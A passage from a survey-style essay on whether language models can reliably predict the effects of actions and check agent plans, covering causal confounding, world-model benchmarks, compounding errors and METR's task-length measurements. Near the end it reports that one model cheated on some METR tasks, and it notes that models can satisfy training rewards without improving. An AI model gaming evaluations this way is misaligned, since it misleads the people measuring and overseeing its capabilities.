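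Confident wording would make this worse, since people who write "the backup is complete" have generally checked. Premise 4 depends on the planner and critic being the same model, but a different model trained on the same kind of text could make this mistake too.

If this is right, critics should wrongly accept plans that depend on facts missing from the prompt. Blocksworld can't show the effect, because its prompts list the whole initial state, leaving nothing more for a plan's author to know. A critic's success there is therefore little evidence that it avoids this error, and its failures there must have another cause. Gui and Toubia's results suggest that it would help to tell the critic how the planner chose its steps and which facts the agent has observed. Better still, the agent can look for the backup before deleting anything.

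Douglas and colleagues describe a related problem that makes a model too cautious. In a game of three rounds, the player chooses a diamond or a heart each time. Three diamonds always win, while starting with a heart wins half the time whatever comes next. Players who choose at random win only a quarter of the games they start with a diamond, because most of them choose a heart later. A model trained on their games and asked for a winning player's first move gives the heart a probability of two thirds, even though the model could choose three diamonds and be sure to win. A critic could undervalue a promising first step in the same way, because most people who took it failed to follow through. This should matter less when the plan spells out every later step.

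### Learning from other people's experiments

Much text describes experiments, which contradicts the causal argument's assumption that text records only what people happened to do. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023), Lampinen, Chan and colleagues point out that experimental data in a scientific paper remain experimental for someone who reads the paper instead of writing it. Descriptions of debugging also record interventions, since a programmer changes one line and reports what happened.

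The researchers argue that a model can learn a method for discovering causes from records of actions, even if it can't learn every causal fact from them. In their first experiment, an expert faced five variables with unknown effects on one another. It set each variable in turn, watched the others, and then used what it had found to make one of them as large as possible. A network learned only by imitating records of the expert, in which variable D never affected variable E, even indirectly. The researchers then tested the network on systems where changing D was the best way to raise E. The network experimented, discovered the link and came close to the best possible score.

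They also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters that DeepMind trained only to predict text. The task was to find out by experiment whether colour, shape or texture determined which object earned a reward. The answer in all four of the prompt's worked examples was one of the same two properties. Chinchilla could still solve new cases in which the answer was the third property, but only when the examples included explanations or reasoning.

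These results depend on two conditions. First, the records must include an expert's experiments and their results, so that nothing hidden from the model guides the expert's choices. The expert's private knowledge in the prize-or-frog example breaks this condition. Second, the model must be able to experiment when it meets a new system. In a follow-up test, watching was not enough. A critic that judges a plan before anyone acts cannot experiment, so Lampinen and colleagues' results support letting an agent try things out, for example on a copy of the database, more than they support trusting its verdict on an untried plan. The systems in their experiments were also small and had no feedback loops.

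Even when a prompt contains experimental results, a model may not use them. In *Evidence-Type Competition*, Xun (2026) trained small networks on artificial systems in which a hidden factor reversed the apparent effect of X on Y. In all 50 test systems, raising X raised Y, but in the observational records high X went with low Y. A network given only experimental results got the direction right in 41 systems and reversed it in 4. A network also given observational records got it right in 18 and reversed it in 19. When Xun deleted the observational records from the second network's input, it got the direction right in 7 of 9 systems, so it could use the experimental results, but the observational records had overridden them.

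The effect persisted in networks with 0.93 billion parameters, where the mixed input led to reversals in 14 of 44 systems, compared with 3 of 50 when the input contained only experiments. But these networks processed only numbers in a fixed format. X also had a positive effect in every training system, so the networks learned to predict one. On a set of textbook problems with effects in both directions, they nearly always predicted an increase. A language model's prompt often mixes the two kinds of evidence, such as a log of past incidents and the result of a test, but Xun did not test models on such material.

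### What a capable agent's choices reveal

Two theorems start from an agent that succeeds and establish what it must have learned. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent that keeps making good decisions after its surroundings change. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a certain treatment. To judge these patients' risks without trial and error, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms. Richens and Everitt prove that any agent that copes with a large enough set of such changes must have learned an approximate causal model, and that the model becomes exact as the agent's decisions approach the best possible.

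The theorem makes strong assumptions. The agent must know what has changed and cope with every change to any single variable, as well as every random mixture of these changes. The theorem also assumes that the agent's decisions do not affect the environment, as when a doctor estimates a risk, so it does not yet cover planning, though the authors expect that it can be extended to it. It also does not show that training will produce such an agent. The authors relate it to an earlier theorem by Elias Bareinboim and colleagues, under which observational data are almost always insufficient to answer every question about interventions. If the training data do not determine the causal structure, no agent can learn from them alone to be this robust.

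Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, deal with agents whose actions do change the world. They assume an environment with a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, in which the rules never change and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent has to achieve sequences of up to n subgoals, including either-or combinations of such sequences. Its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent. They prove that its choices then determine every transition probability P to within

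√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If an outcome happens half the time, the choices of an agent with δ = 0.2 and sequences of 51 subgoals must determine the outcome's probability to within about 0.11. With 201 subgoals, the margin falls to about 0.06. Anyone who can query the agent can estimate these probabilities without looking inside it, by offering it pairs of incompatible goals. For instance, suppose the agent can succeed either by having a door open at most k times in 100 attempts or by having it open more than k times. The value of k at which the agent switches goals shows roughly how often it acts as if the door will open.

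Richens and colleagues tried this on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The extracted probabilities were still accurate on average, and they became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

This is a serious argument against the view that a language model could become a good general planner without knowing what actions do. But it doesn't guarantee that such a planner can predict rare accidents. For an accident with a probability of one in 1,000, the same agent with 51 subgoals has an error margin of about seven in 1,000, so it could meet the conditions while treating the accident as impossible.

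The result also doesn't extend to short-sighted agents, which pursue only goals they can reach with their next action. A second theorem shows that even if such an agent always chooses perfectly, nobody can recover the transition probabilities from its choices, even approximately. Roughly, choosing well requires only knowing which action is better, not how likely each one is to work. A model that is good at picking the next step may therefore lack the predictions needed to judge a whole plan.

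The first theorem also doesn't show that an agent uses its knowledge to plan. The knowledge is in the planner's choices, and the same network may not use it when prompted to judge a plan. Richens and colleagues left open what happens when the agent sees only part of the state, as most software agents do. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) addresses that case.

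### Training a model on its own actions

If a model chooses an action using only the text in its context, no private knowledge influences the choice, so the model can learn the effect of do(action) in that context from what follows. Other people's records can be confounded because they may omit knowledge that influenced the choice. The confounding can return if developers later train on logs that omit part of what the model saw.

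Douglas and colleagues tested this with a padlock of 15 switches. Experts who knew the code opened it at the first attempt. The first ten digits of the code were the same in every game, but the last five varied, and the records did not show the code. A network trained on these records predicted that the lock would open once it had set the last switches, as the lock always had for the experts. After further training on its own attempts, a measure of the gap between its predictions and the truth fell from 1.39 to 0.18. Its success rate barely changed, from 16% to 17%, so the training had mainly corrected its predictions, which is what a critic needs.

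The causal objection applies to training on text prediction alone, so later training on checked outcomes weakens it. Such training can also help a model reason about interventions when someone supplies the causal structure. In *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5 models a full description of ten linked variables and asked for the probability of one variable after an observation or an intervention. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning, using a program to check each answer. In the 7- and 32-billion-parameter models, the training reduced derivation errors, including treating an intervention as an observation. The 3-billion-parameter model mostly stopped working through the problem and guessed.

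An agent rarely receives a causal diagram of its situation. *InterveneBench* (Shi, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests models under conditions closer to an agent's, using 744 published social-science studies and asking models to reason about a policy's effects without such a diagram. Practice on real outcomes is also limited, because an agent can click a harmless button thousands of times but can't delete a company's only database to see what happens. Unless developers build realistic copies of such systems, the model will have the least experience with the actions that most need checking.

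## How accurately language models predict what one action will do

Premise 2 is that language models predict the effects of actions unreliably, and researchers can test this one action at a time. An agent works in a game, on a shopping site or in a terminal while software records each action and what the agent observed next. The model being tested is given the real history up to some point, along with the next action, and predicts the resulting observation. Researchers then compare this prediction with the recorded observation. The model is never given its own earlier predictions, so these tests don't measure how errors build up over several steps.

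### Scoring a predicted observation

The simplest score is exact match, the share of predictions identical to the real observation. It suits a game that always describes the same event in the same words, but it understates accuracy when the wording can vary. If the environment returns "You put the mug in the sink" and the model predicted "The mug is now in the sink", the prediction counts as wrong.

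Researchers therefore also use looser scores. Some count the words that the two texts share. Others compare embeddings, lists of numbers that a separate network computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Still others are judgments by people or another language model. Looser scores can miss mistakes, though. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) warns that the embedding of a tool's reply may barely change when a value in it is missing.

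Exact-match scores can also overstate how well a model predicts the effects of actions. Many actions change nothing, such as pushing a locked door, and a model can get these right by copying the previous state. *RLVR-World* (2025) reports on a model that scored 57.0% overall but predicted 73.6% of cases correctly when the state stayed the same and only 33.1% when it changed.

Other actions change the state without showing the change in their output. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) gives the example of deleting a file, which may produce no informative output. A model that predicts a blank line is then exactly right, even if it fails to account for another program that needs the file. A critic has to account for that program, so a high score on predicting observations is necessary for judging plans but not always sufficient.

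### GPT-4 in text games

*Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (Wang, Todd and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first large test of this kind, ByteSized32-State-Prediction. It has 76,369 transitions from 31 text games about everyday and scientific tasks. Each state lists every object with its properties, so differences in wording don't affect the scoring. GPT-4 received the current state, an action and usually the rules of the game, and had to write the next state.

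The researchers separated changes that the action causes directly from changes that the environment then makes by itself. For example, if an agent turns on the tap above a cup in the sink, the action changes the tap from off to on, and the environment then fills the cup. When something did change, GPT-4 correctly predicted at most 77.1% of the direct changes and 49.7% of the environmental ones. When it had to predict both together, its best score was 59.9%, and it often left out environmental changes that it could predict when asked about them separately. Without the rules, its best score on environmental changes fell to 24.4%.

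Most errors involved arithmetic, common sense or scientific knowledge, such as working out a temperature. Four of the researchers also tried the task and averaged 80% on cases where GPT-4 averaged about 50%. The comparison favoured the humans because it used the five games on which GPT-4 had been worst at predicting direct changes.

GPT-4 is an old model, but the distinction between the two kinds of change is still useful. A planner usually chooses an action for its direct effect. If the critic also predicts only that effect, it will approve a plan that, for example, leaves a tap running.

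### Prompted models and trained models

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a broader comparison in *From Word to World*, testing seven commercial models in five environments. ALFWorld is a text game about household chores, ScienceWorld simulates school science experiments, and TextWorld generates text adventures. WebShop simulates a shopping site, and StableToolBench contains the replies of many online tools. The researchers tested each model first with instructions alone and then with three example transitions in the prompt.

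They also fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, to predict the environment's next reply. For training data, they recorded GPT-4o acting in the environments, with 40,000 episodes for each of the three games and 70,000 for WebShop. For StableToolBench, they used a public set of 160,000 single calls. They kept GPT-4o's failures as well as its successes so that the data would cover more kinds of behaviour.

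The table gives the percentage of predictions that matched exactly. A match also required the model to predict correctly whether the agent had completed its task.

| Model | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | TextWorld | WebShop | StableToolBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, no examples | 35.1 | 13.1 | 9.2 | 46.1 | 0 |
| GPT-5, three examples | 67.1 | 49.4 | 44.3 | 65.9 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | 64.7 | 56.8 | 17.7 | 58.8 | 0 |
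| Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | 77.0 | 73.1 | 49.1 | 56.7 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 99.9 | 98.6 | 70.6 | 79.1 | 48.9 |

The scores without examples probably measure wording as much as knowledge. On ALFWorld, GPT-4o-mini scored 45.2%, while GPT-5, a much stronger model, scored 35.1%. Three examples nearly doubled GPT-5's score. They can't teach a model much about how a household works, but they do show how the game phrases its replies. The fine-tuned models were trained on thousands of examples of that phrasing, so some of their lead must come from it too. On StableToolBench, where replies vary most, the fine-tuned Qwen model scored 79.2% on a measure of shared words and 48.9% on exact matches.

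Extra information also helped the world model reach near-perfect results on ALFWorld and ScienceWorld. Li and colleagues gave it a full description of the initial state in these two games, which can include things the agent can't see, such as the contents of a closed drawer. These scores therefore show that a small model can learn an environment's rules and apply them to a known state, but an agent in an unfamiliar kitchen would have to guess what is in the drawer.

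### Replaying imagined plans

Exact match treats a harmless slip and a fatal one alike. To find out which errors mattered, Li and colleagues let agents carry out whole tasks inside the fine-tuned Qwen model, which played the part of the environment. They then replayed the same actions in the real environment and computed a consistency ratio:

consistency ratio = success rate of the replayed actions / success rate when the agent works in the real environment.

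GPT-4o completed 29.4% of WebShop tasks when it used the real site. The actions it took inside the world model completed only 16.5% of tasks when replayed on the real site, a ratio of 0.56. Across seven agents, this ratio averaged 0.96 on ALFWorld, 0.91 on ScienceWorld, 0.92 on TextWorld and 0.67 on WebShop.

WebShop's low ratio came mainly from errors in the predicted search results. The world model has no list of the shop's products, so it makes up plausible ones, and the agent then tries to buy products that don't exist. Starting GPT-4o's episodes with real search results raised its ratio from 0.56 to nearly 1, so the model could apparently predict what the shop's buttons do.

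The ratio can overstate how accurate the predictions are. It compares two overall success rates, so an agent can succeed on different tasks in each setting and still get a ratio of 1. It also doesn't show how often the world model wrongly predicted success. On TextWorld, all of Gemini 2.5 Flash's attempts succeeded inside the world model, but only 76.3% succeeded when replayed. A critic that relied on this world model would have wrongly accepted almost a quarter of those attempts, even though the agent's ratio was 0.76 and the average for the game was 0.92.

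### Learning from the model's own actions

Fine-tuning rewards a model for reproducing the exact words of the next observation. Reinforcement World Model Learning, or RWML, instead rewards it for getting close to the meaning. The researchers first let the model act in an environment and recorded what followed each action. The model then had to reason about each recorded action and predict the observation. On ALFWorld, the reward for a prediction ŝ of the real observation s was

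r = 1 if 1 − cos(E(ŝ), E(s)) < 0.2, and 0 otherwise,

where E(·) is the embedding of a text and cos measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction. For each case the model made several attempts, and training made the ones that scored above the group's average more likely.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on ALFWorld and Qwen3-8B on τ²-Bench, in which an agent answers customers and calls software tools. The share of predictions that earned the full reward rose from 16.8% to 76.2% on new ALFWorld cases and from 18.9% to 73.8% on τ²-Bench. A model can learn to satisfy its reward without becoming more accurate, so the researchers also hired two people to judge predictions without knowing which model had made them. The judges accepted a prediction only if it contained everything needed for the task. By their count, accuracy rose from 11% to 67% on ALFWorld and from 13% to 61%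 on τ²-Bench. The τ²-Bench task was easier than it sounds because the researchers had replaced the values in tool replies with their types, so the model had to predict that a reply would contain a customer's name, but not what the name was.

In one of the team's examples, an agent looking for a knife is about to walk to a countertop it hasn't seen, so the trained model has to guess what is there. It predicts a knife, a spoon, a bowl, a bottle and a fork. The countertop actually has a spoon, forks and bottles, but only butter knives. The prediction is a reasonable guess about kitchens and gives the agent a good reason to go and look, but it would be a poor basis for approving a plan whose next step is to pick up the knife.

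In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of training with controls and had a different language model judge the predictions. They found a smaller gain on ALFWorld, from 45.8% to 57.0%. The same starting model has scored 11%, 16.8% and 45.8% on ALFWorld, depending on the judge and the test cases, so scores from different studies can't be compared directly.

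In one control, Che and colleagues replaced the reward with a coin flip. Accuracy on ALFWorld still rose to 52.8%, which suggests that much of the gain there didn't depend on learning correct outcomes. The result was clearer on ScienceWorld, where training on the real observations raised accuracy from 36.7% to 71.7%. Coin-flip rewards left it at 33.9%, and training on observations from other moments cut it to 10.1%.

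The audit also casts doubt on task success as evidence of better prediction. In the version of ALFWorld that lists the available actions, training on real observations raised the agent's success rate from 11.5% to 37.3%, but training on the wrong observations raised it to 34.6%. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* reports a control that suggests the opposite. Rewarding only well-formed output raised success from 13.0% to 15.1%, compared with 32.6% for the full method. That control may have been too weak, because this kind of training learns only from differences in reward between attempts. Those differences disappear once every attempt is well formed, but they would persist if rewards were assigned by coin flip.

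### Predicting what code will do

Programs are a convenient source of transitions, because a computer can run them and record every step. *CWM* (2025) describes Meta's Code World Model, a language model with 32 billion parameters trained partly on such records. Meta's researchers ran more than 120 million Python functions and saved the local variables as each line ran. The model learned from these traces through the usual objective of predicting text. The action is a line of code and the observation is the variables afterwards, so if x is 3 and the line is "x = x + 2", the model has to predict that x is 5. The training data also included three million episodes in which an agent edited files and ran commands in real code repositories.

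The finished model scored 94.3% on the output part of CruxEval, which tests whether a model can predict what a short function will return. This score can't be attributed to the traces alone, because the model also had extensive reinforcement learning on programming and mathematics problems. The traces from functions also leave out global variables and effects outside the program. Outside effects, such as deleting a file or sending a message, are the most important for an agent to check in advance. The episodes from repositories cover some of these outside effects.

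### Newer models on seven kinds of environment

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, extended this approach to seven kinds of environment, including terminals, web search, software repair and phone apps. The team trained two models in three stages on more than ten million recorded episodes. The first stage was next-token prediction on the episodes and on professional texts about subjects such as law and medicine. The loss gave little weight to replies that merely repeated the agent's request. The second stage taught the models to reason before predicting. The third used reinforcement learning, with a reward that came mostly from a language model's judgement and partly from programs that checked facts exactly.

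The team also published a test, AgentWorldBench, with 2,170 cases from real environments. GPT-5.2 compares each prediction with the real observation and rates the prediction's format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and completeness. The score is the average of these ratings, scaled to 100, so it isn't the percentage of predictions that were correct.

| Model | Overall | Terminal | Software repair | Web search |
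|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 56.6 | 59.2 | 64.1 | 35.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 58.3 | 53.7 | 66.3 | 37.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.6 | 52.5 | 59.1 | 30.2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, before this training | 54.7 | 55.3 | 64.4 | 30.8 |
| Qwen-AgentWorld-397B | 58.7 | 57.7 | 68.5 | 37.8 |

Training on transitions raised the large Qwen model's score by four points and a smaller one's by almost nine, from 47.7 to 56.4. But the best trained model scored less than half a point higher than GPT-5.4, which had no special training for the test. The Qwen models may also have had an advantage, because their reinforcement learning used the same five criteria as the test. In *From Word to World*, by contrast, a tiny specialized model far outscored much larger general models. That model was tested on cases from the environments it had trained on, while the Qwen team kept the sources of its training and test data separate.

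The models scored lowest on factual accuracy out of the five criteria, whichever of three language models did the judging. They predicted the form of a reply better than its content. The scoring is also lenient about some facts. The result of a calculation must match exactly, but the version of a program installed before the episode began only has to be plausible. This is fair for building a realistic training environment, since a simulator has no way to determine the version. But a model critiquing a plan needs the real version, because a command may work on one version and fail on another.

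### Is the limit in the objective or in the data?

The fine-tuned models in *From Word to World* learned by next-token prediction, which, according to premise 1, is why models don't know what actions do. With suitable data, this training produced almost perfect predictions in two environments, so the objective doesn't prevent a language model from learning a transition function. Part of the problem must be that ordinary text seldom records a full situation, an action and what followed. The fine-tuning records also avoid much of the confounding described in the previous section, because they include the text GPT-4o used to choose its actions.

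How much training data a model needs depends on the environment. Li and colleagues found that accuracy in the three games levelled off after about 20,000 episodes, and that a model with 1.5 billion parameters was enough to learn most of the games' rules. Accuracy on WebShop kept improving up to about 70,000 episodes, and accuracy on StableToolBench was still improving at 160,000. Every new tool can bring its own rules and data, so a model may never see enough of them.

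Next-token training on observations can also harm the model being trained. In the RWML experiments, fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B this way to predict ALFWorld's responses cut its success rate as an agent from 13.0% to 2.8% and its score on a general knowledge test from 77.3% to 67.2%. RWML lowered the knowledge score only to 74.9%. The harm matters less if the world model is a separate program, but in self-critique the same model has to plan and judge.

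### Outside the training data

Trained models still work well in some unfamiliar settings. The world models in *From Word to World* did so in ALFWorld homes with new layouts and room types. The Qwen team found that reinforcement learning on terminal episodes alone raised scores on software repair by 11.5 points and on web search by 11.8. They take this as evidence that the model learned general facts about how environments respond. But the gains appeared within the first ten training steps, so the training may mostly have taught the model to use knowledge it already had, or to write the kind of answer that the judge scores highly.

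Language models predict less accurately when an agent behaves in new ways than when it enters new rooms, even in a familiar environment. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) describes an agent that improved with practice in the game ScienceWorld while a fixed world model predicted the results of its actions. The share of exact predictions fell from 81% to 68% as the agent's behaviour changed, although the game's rules stayed the same. A world model that kept training on the agent's latest actions stayed between 84% and 86%. When an action ended an episode, this model predicted the ending about three quarters of the time, compared with about half for the fixed model.

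The same problem appears when agents differ in ability. A ScienceWorld model trained on 4,000 GPT-4o episodes had a consistency ratio of only 0.49 for the weaker GPT-4o-mini, which tends to do things that GPT-4o would not. Replacing three quarters of the data with episodes from three other agents, none of them GPT-4o-mini, raised this to 0.81. A critic has to predict the results of bad actions as well as good ones, so if its training data come mostly from competent agents, it will be least accurate on the plans it should reject.

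More training can't supply facts about a particular company's files or customers. In *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-Time Scaling Without Environment Replica*, Li, Inan and colleagues (2026) let the model look these facts up before predicting. It could read the real environment but not change it, and could run short programs on what it found. They had GPT-5.4 work through tasks using predicted observations, then carried out the resulting actions in the real environment. On the easiest tasks in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, the actions succeeded 20.9% of the time when the model predicted each observation from a fixed prompt and 82.2% when it could look things up. With lookups, an open Qwen model also did better than Qwen-AgentWorld-35B, which builds on the same model but had to predict from a fixed prompt.

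Choosing what to read one step at a time matters because one record often shows where to find the next. For example, a customer's record lists an account, the account lists a policy, and the policy contains the exception that decides whether a refund goes through. If each of three records could point to any of ten others, a model that chooses each record after reading the last needs at most four reads. The researchers prove that a model that must choose all its records in advance needs close to 1,000 reads to be almost sure of including the right one.

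## Whether errors build up over long chains of steps

In the previous section's tests, the model was given the real history before each prediction, but a model that checks a whole plan in advance must base each prediction on its own earlier ones. LeCun argues that even a small error rate ruins long outputs from autoregressive models, and he has expressed this argument as a formula.

### The formula

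LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, pictured all the texts a model could write as a tree that branches at every token. The correct answers form a smaller tree inside it. Suppose each new token has probability e of leaving the smaller tree. The first token stays inside with probability 1 − e and the first two with probability (1 − e)², so for an answer of n tokens

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ.

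If the error rate e is 0.01, an answer of 100 tokens is correct 37% of the time and an answer of 1,000 tokens 0.004% of the time. Cutting e to 0.001 raises the figure for 1,000 tokens to 37%, so with an error rate ten times lower, an answer can be ten times as long and just as likely to be correct. For any fixed e, however, the probability of a correct answer falls towards zero as the answer grows. LeCun concluded that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

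The same formula applies to a rollout if e is the chance of a wrong prediction at each action. A world model that predicts 98.6% of steps correctly, like the best one on ScienceWorld, would get every step of a 50-step rollout right only 49% of the time.

Small gains in accuracy matter a great deal under this formula. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange it to give the number of steps H that a model completes without error with probability s, when its accuracy per step is p:

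H = ln s / ln p.

For s = 1/2, a model with 99% accuracy can complete 69 steps, and one with 99.9% accuracy can complete 693. On a test of single steps, the second model would score less than one percentage point higher than the first. So even if the formula is right, it sets no fixed limit on the number of steps a model can complete unless something stops the error rate e from falling.

### Which tokens count

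Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but questions the formula's assumptions: that the error rate is the same at every position, that errors are independent, that a model never recovers from an error, and that every token is equally important.

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, reject the last of these assumptions. They cite a measurement in which only about 9% of the tokens in natural text depended on distant context. Grammar and nearby words largely determine the rest. If k of the n tokens are key tokens of this kind, the chance of a correct answer is roughly

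(1 − e_key)ᵏ · (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where e_key is the error rate on key tokens and e_non the much lower rate on the others. With a 1% error rate on 90 key tokens and almost no errors on the other 910, a text of 1,000 tokens is correct 40% of the time.

The decline is still exponential if the number of key tokens grows in proportion to the length. Arbuzov and colleagues suppose that it grows more slowly, because even a book-length argument depends on a limited number of critical decisions. However, they had no single test that measured both the number of key tokens and the two error rates. Their assumption seems doubtful for plans. Every action in a Blocksworld plan has preconditions, so a plan twice as long has about twice as many places where it can go wrong.

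### When a model can recover

Allowing for recovery changes the result much more. Miranda suggests comparing the formula with a chain that has two states, on track and off track. At each step, a process that is on track goes wrong with probability e, and one that is off track recovers with probability r. If pₜ is the probability of being on track after t steps, then

pₜ₊₁ = (1 − e) · pₜ + r · (1 − pₜ).

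This probability settles at r / (r + e), where as many processes recover at each step as go wrong. With e = 0.01 and r = 0.2, that is 0.2/0.21, or about 95%. The probability comes very close to this level within 20 steps and stays there, whether the chain runs for 100 steps or 100,000.

This only works if every error can be repaired. If one error in fifty is permanent, the process avoids permanent failure about 83% of the time over 1,000 steps, but only about 15% over 10,000. The chance of success then declines exponentially, as in LeCun's argument, but with e replaced by the much lower rate of permanent errors.

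A model can often correct mistakes in its written reasoning. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) repeats the claim that a model cannot roll back an early error. The wrong tokens do stay in the text, but the model can correct them in a later line. For example, it may write that the hand is empty, notice two lines later that the hand is holding block A, and correct itself. In LeCun's tree, the text was still within the set of correct answers after the wrong line, because a correct ending was still possible. His e should therefore count only the mistakes that the model fails to catch.

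A model can revise its reasoning but may be unable to undo an action, so it helps to check a plan before carrying it out.

But the check also has a weakness, because a critic working through a rollout doesn't see the results of real actions. An agent that acts can notice when a result contradicts what it expected, so we should expect the critic to recover from errors less often.

### Drifting away from the training text

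Critics of LeCun's argument often point out that models revise their answers while reasoning. If the chance of a wrong final answer can fall as the text gets longer, errors don't always build up, and his formula doesn't hold in general.

A stronger version of his argument doesn't assume that errors are permanent. A model learns from text that people wrote, but when it generates an answer, it continues its own text. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. Each small deviation makes the context less like the training data, which may make the next prediction less reliable. A network that learns to drive by copying careful drivers has a similar problem. Its training data contains hardly any examples of a car half off the road, so it hasn't learned how to steer back.

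A model's output drifts further from human text as it gets longer. Suppose each token the model writes is, on average, D bits less probable as human writing than as the model's own. Over n tokens, the difference adds up to nD bits. If D = 0.01, the difference for a typical 1,000-token output is about 10 bits, which makes the output about 2¹⁰, or roughly 1,000, times less probable as human writing than as the model's own.

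But improbable text isn't necessarily wrong, since a plan can be oddly worded and still valid. The argument shows that a model writing at length will have to work from unfamiliar contexts, but only experiments can show how well it does there. In the taxi-route experiments, the networks trained on shortest routes could not handle detours, but the one trained on random walks could.

Reinforcement learning can give language models similar practice away from the usual path. A model that trains on its own attempts runs into its own mistakes, and it gets the reward only if it recovers from them.

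### A test of long execution

Sinha and colleagues tested this kind of drift with a task that requires no planning. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns whole numbers between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. At each turn the model receives a word and adds its number to a running total, so the list of words serves as the plan and the total as the state.

The researchers first told the models to answer without reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best model, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns more than half the time. Accuracy on each turn fell as the task went on.

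To find out why, the team replaced some of the model's earlier answers with wrong ones. The more wrong answers the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history had no errors, so length alone was no longer much of a problem for them, but they still did worse when the history contained errors. Prompting models to verify their own answers didn't fully solve the problem.

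When Qwen3 models reasoned before each answer, their accuracy at turn 100 was stable even if every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have made the models less likely to continue the pattern of the earlier text, or the models may have worked on each turn separately, since their reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers. The test counts a turn as correct if the model updates the total correctly, even from a wrong total. A high score therefore means that old errors did not cause new ones, but the total may still include the old errors.

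The team also gave models many words at once and measured the longest list each could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, two of the largest open models of 2025, could add up no more than six words. Among models that reasoned first, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120 words, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. Under LeCun's formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one uncorrected error in 10,000 steps.

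Adding numbers is easier than following a plan, because a model can add them in any order and no step has preconditions. But the result shows that autoregressive generation does not by itself prevent long chains of correct steps.

### How long a task agents can finish

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures length on more realistic work by timing human experts on software tasks. It then estimates the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, called its 50% time horizon. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, gives a horizon of around 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and reports that the horizon has doubled about every seven months since 2019. It attributes the growth mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, which fits the chain with recovery better than LeCun's formula.

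The pattern of failures also conflicts with the formula. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If each run were an independent coin flip, all six would agree on only about 3% of tasks. Most failures therefore seem to come from something in a particular task that the agent can't do, not from random errors that could happen at any step.

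Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found another departure from a constant error rate. In results from 26 models on 228 tasks, difficulty for the models hardly rose between tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take 30. If the risk of failure per minute were constant, a model that succeeded on 90% of two-minute tasks would succeed on 21% of 30-minute ones. The comparison is rough because human working time doesn't measure the number of steps, and longer tasks may be of a different kind.

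By 2026 METR's tests were nearly too easy to measure the best agents. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that in June METR could not settle on a figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model had cheated on some tasks. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

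In November 2026, METR released an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The growth rate is more certain than the task lengths. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied how METR's analysis treats human completion times. The doubling time never moved by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the task lengths by a factor of 2.3.

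Agents do worse when success is harder to check. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations and to score philosophical arguments. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring the arguments. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found that at an 80% success rate, task lengths extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times those measured for work inside OpenAI and 41 times those for work inside Google. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees.

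These measurements are strong evidence that language models can complete long tasks, but weaker evidence about whether they can check a plan in advance. A software agent can run its code, read the error message and try again, so it can correct a wrong prediction soon after making it.

### Plans of several hundred steps

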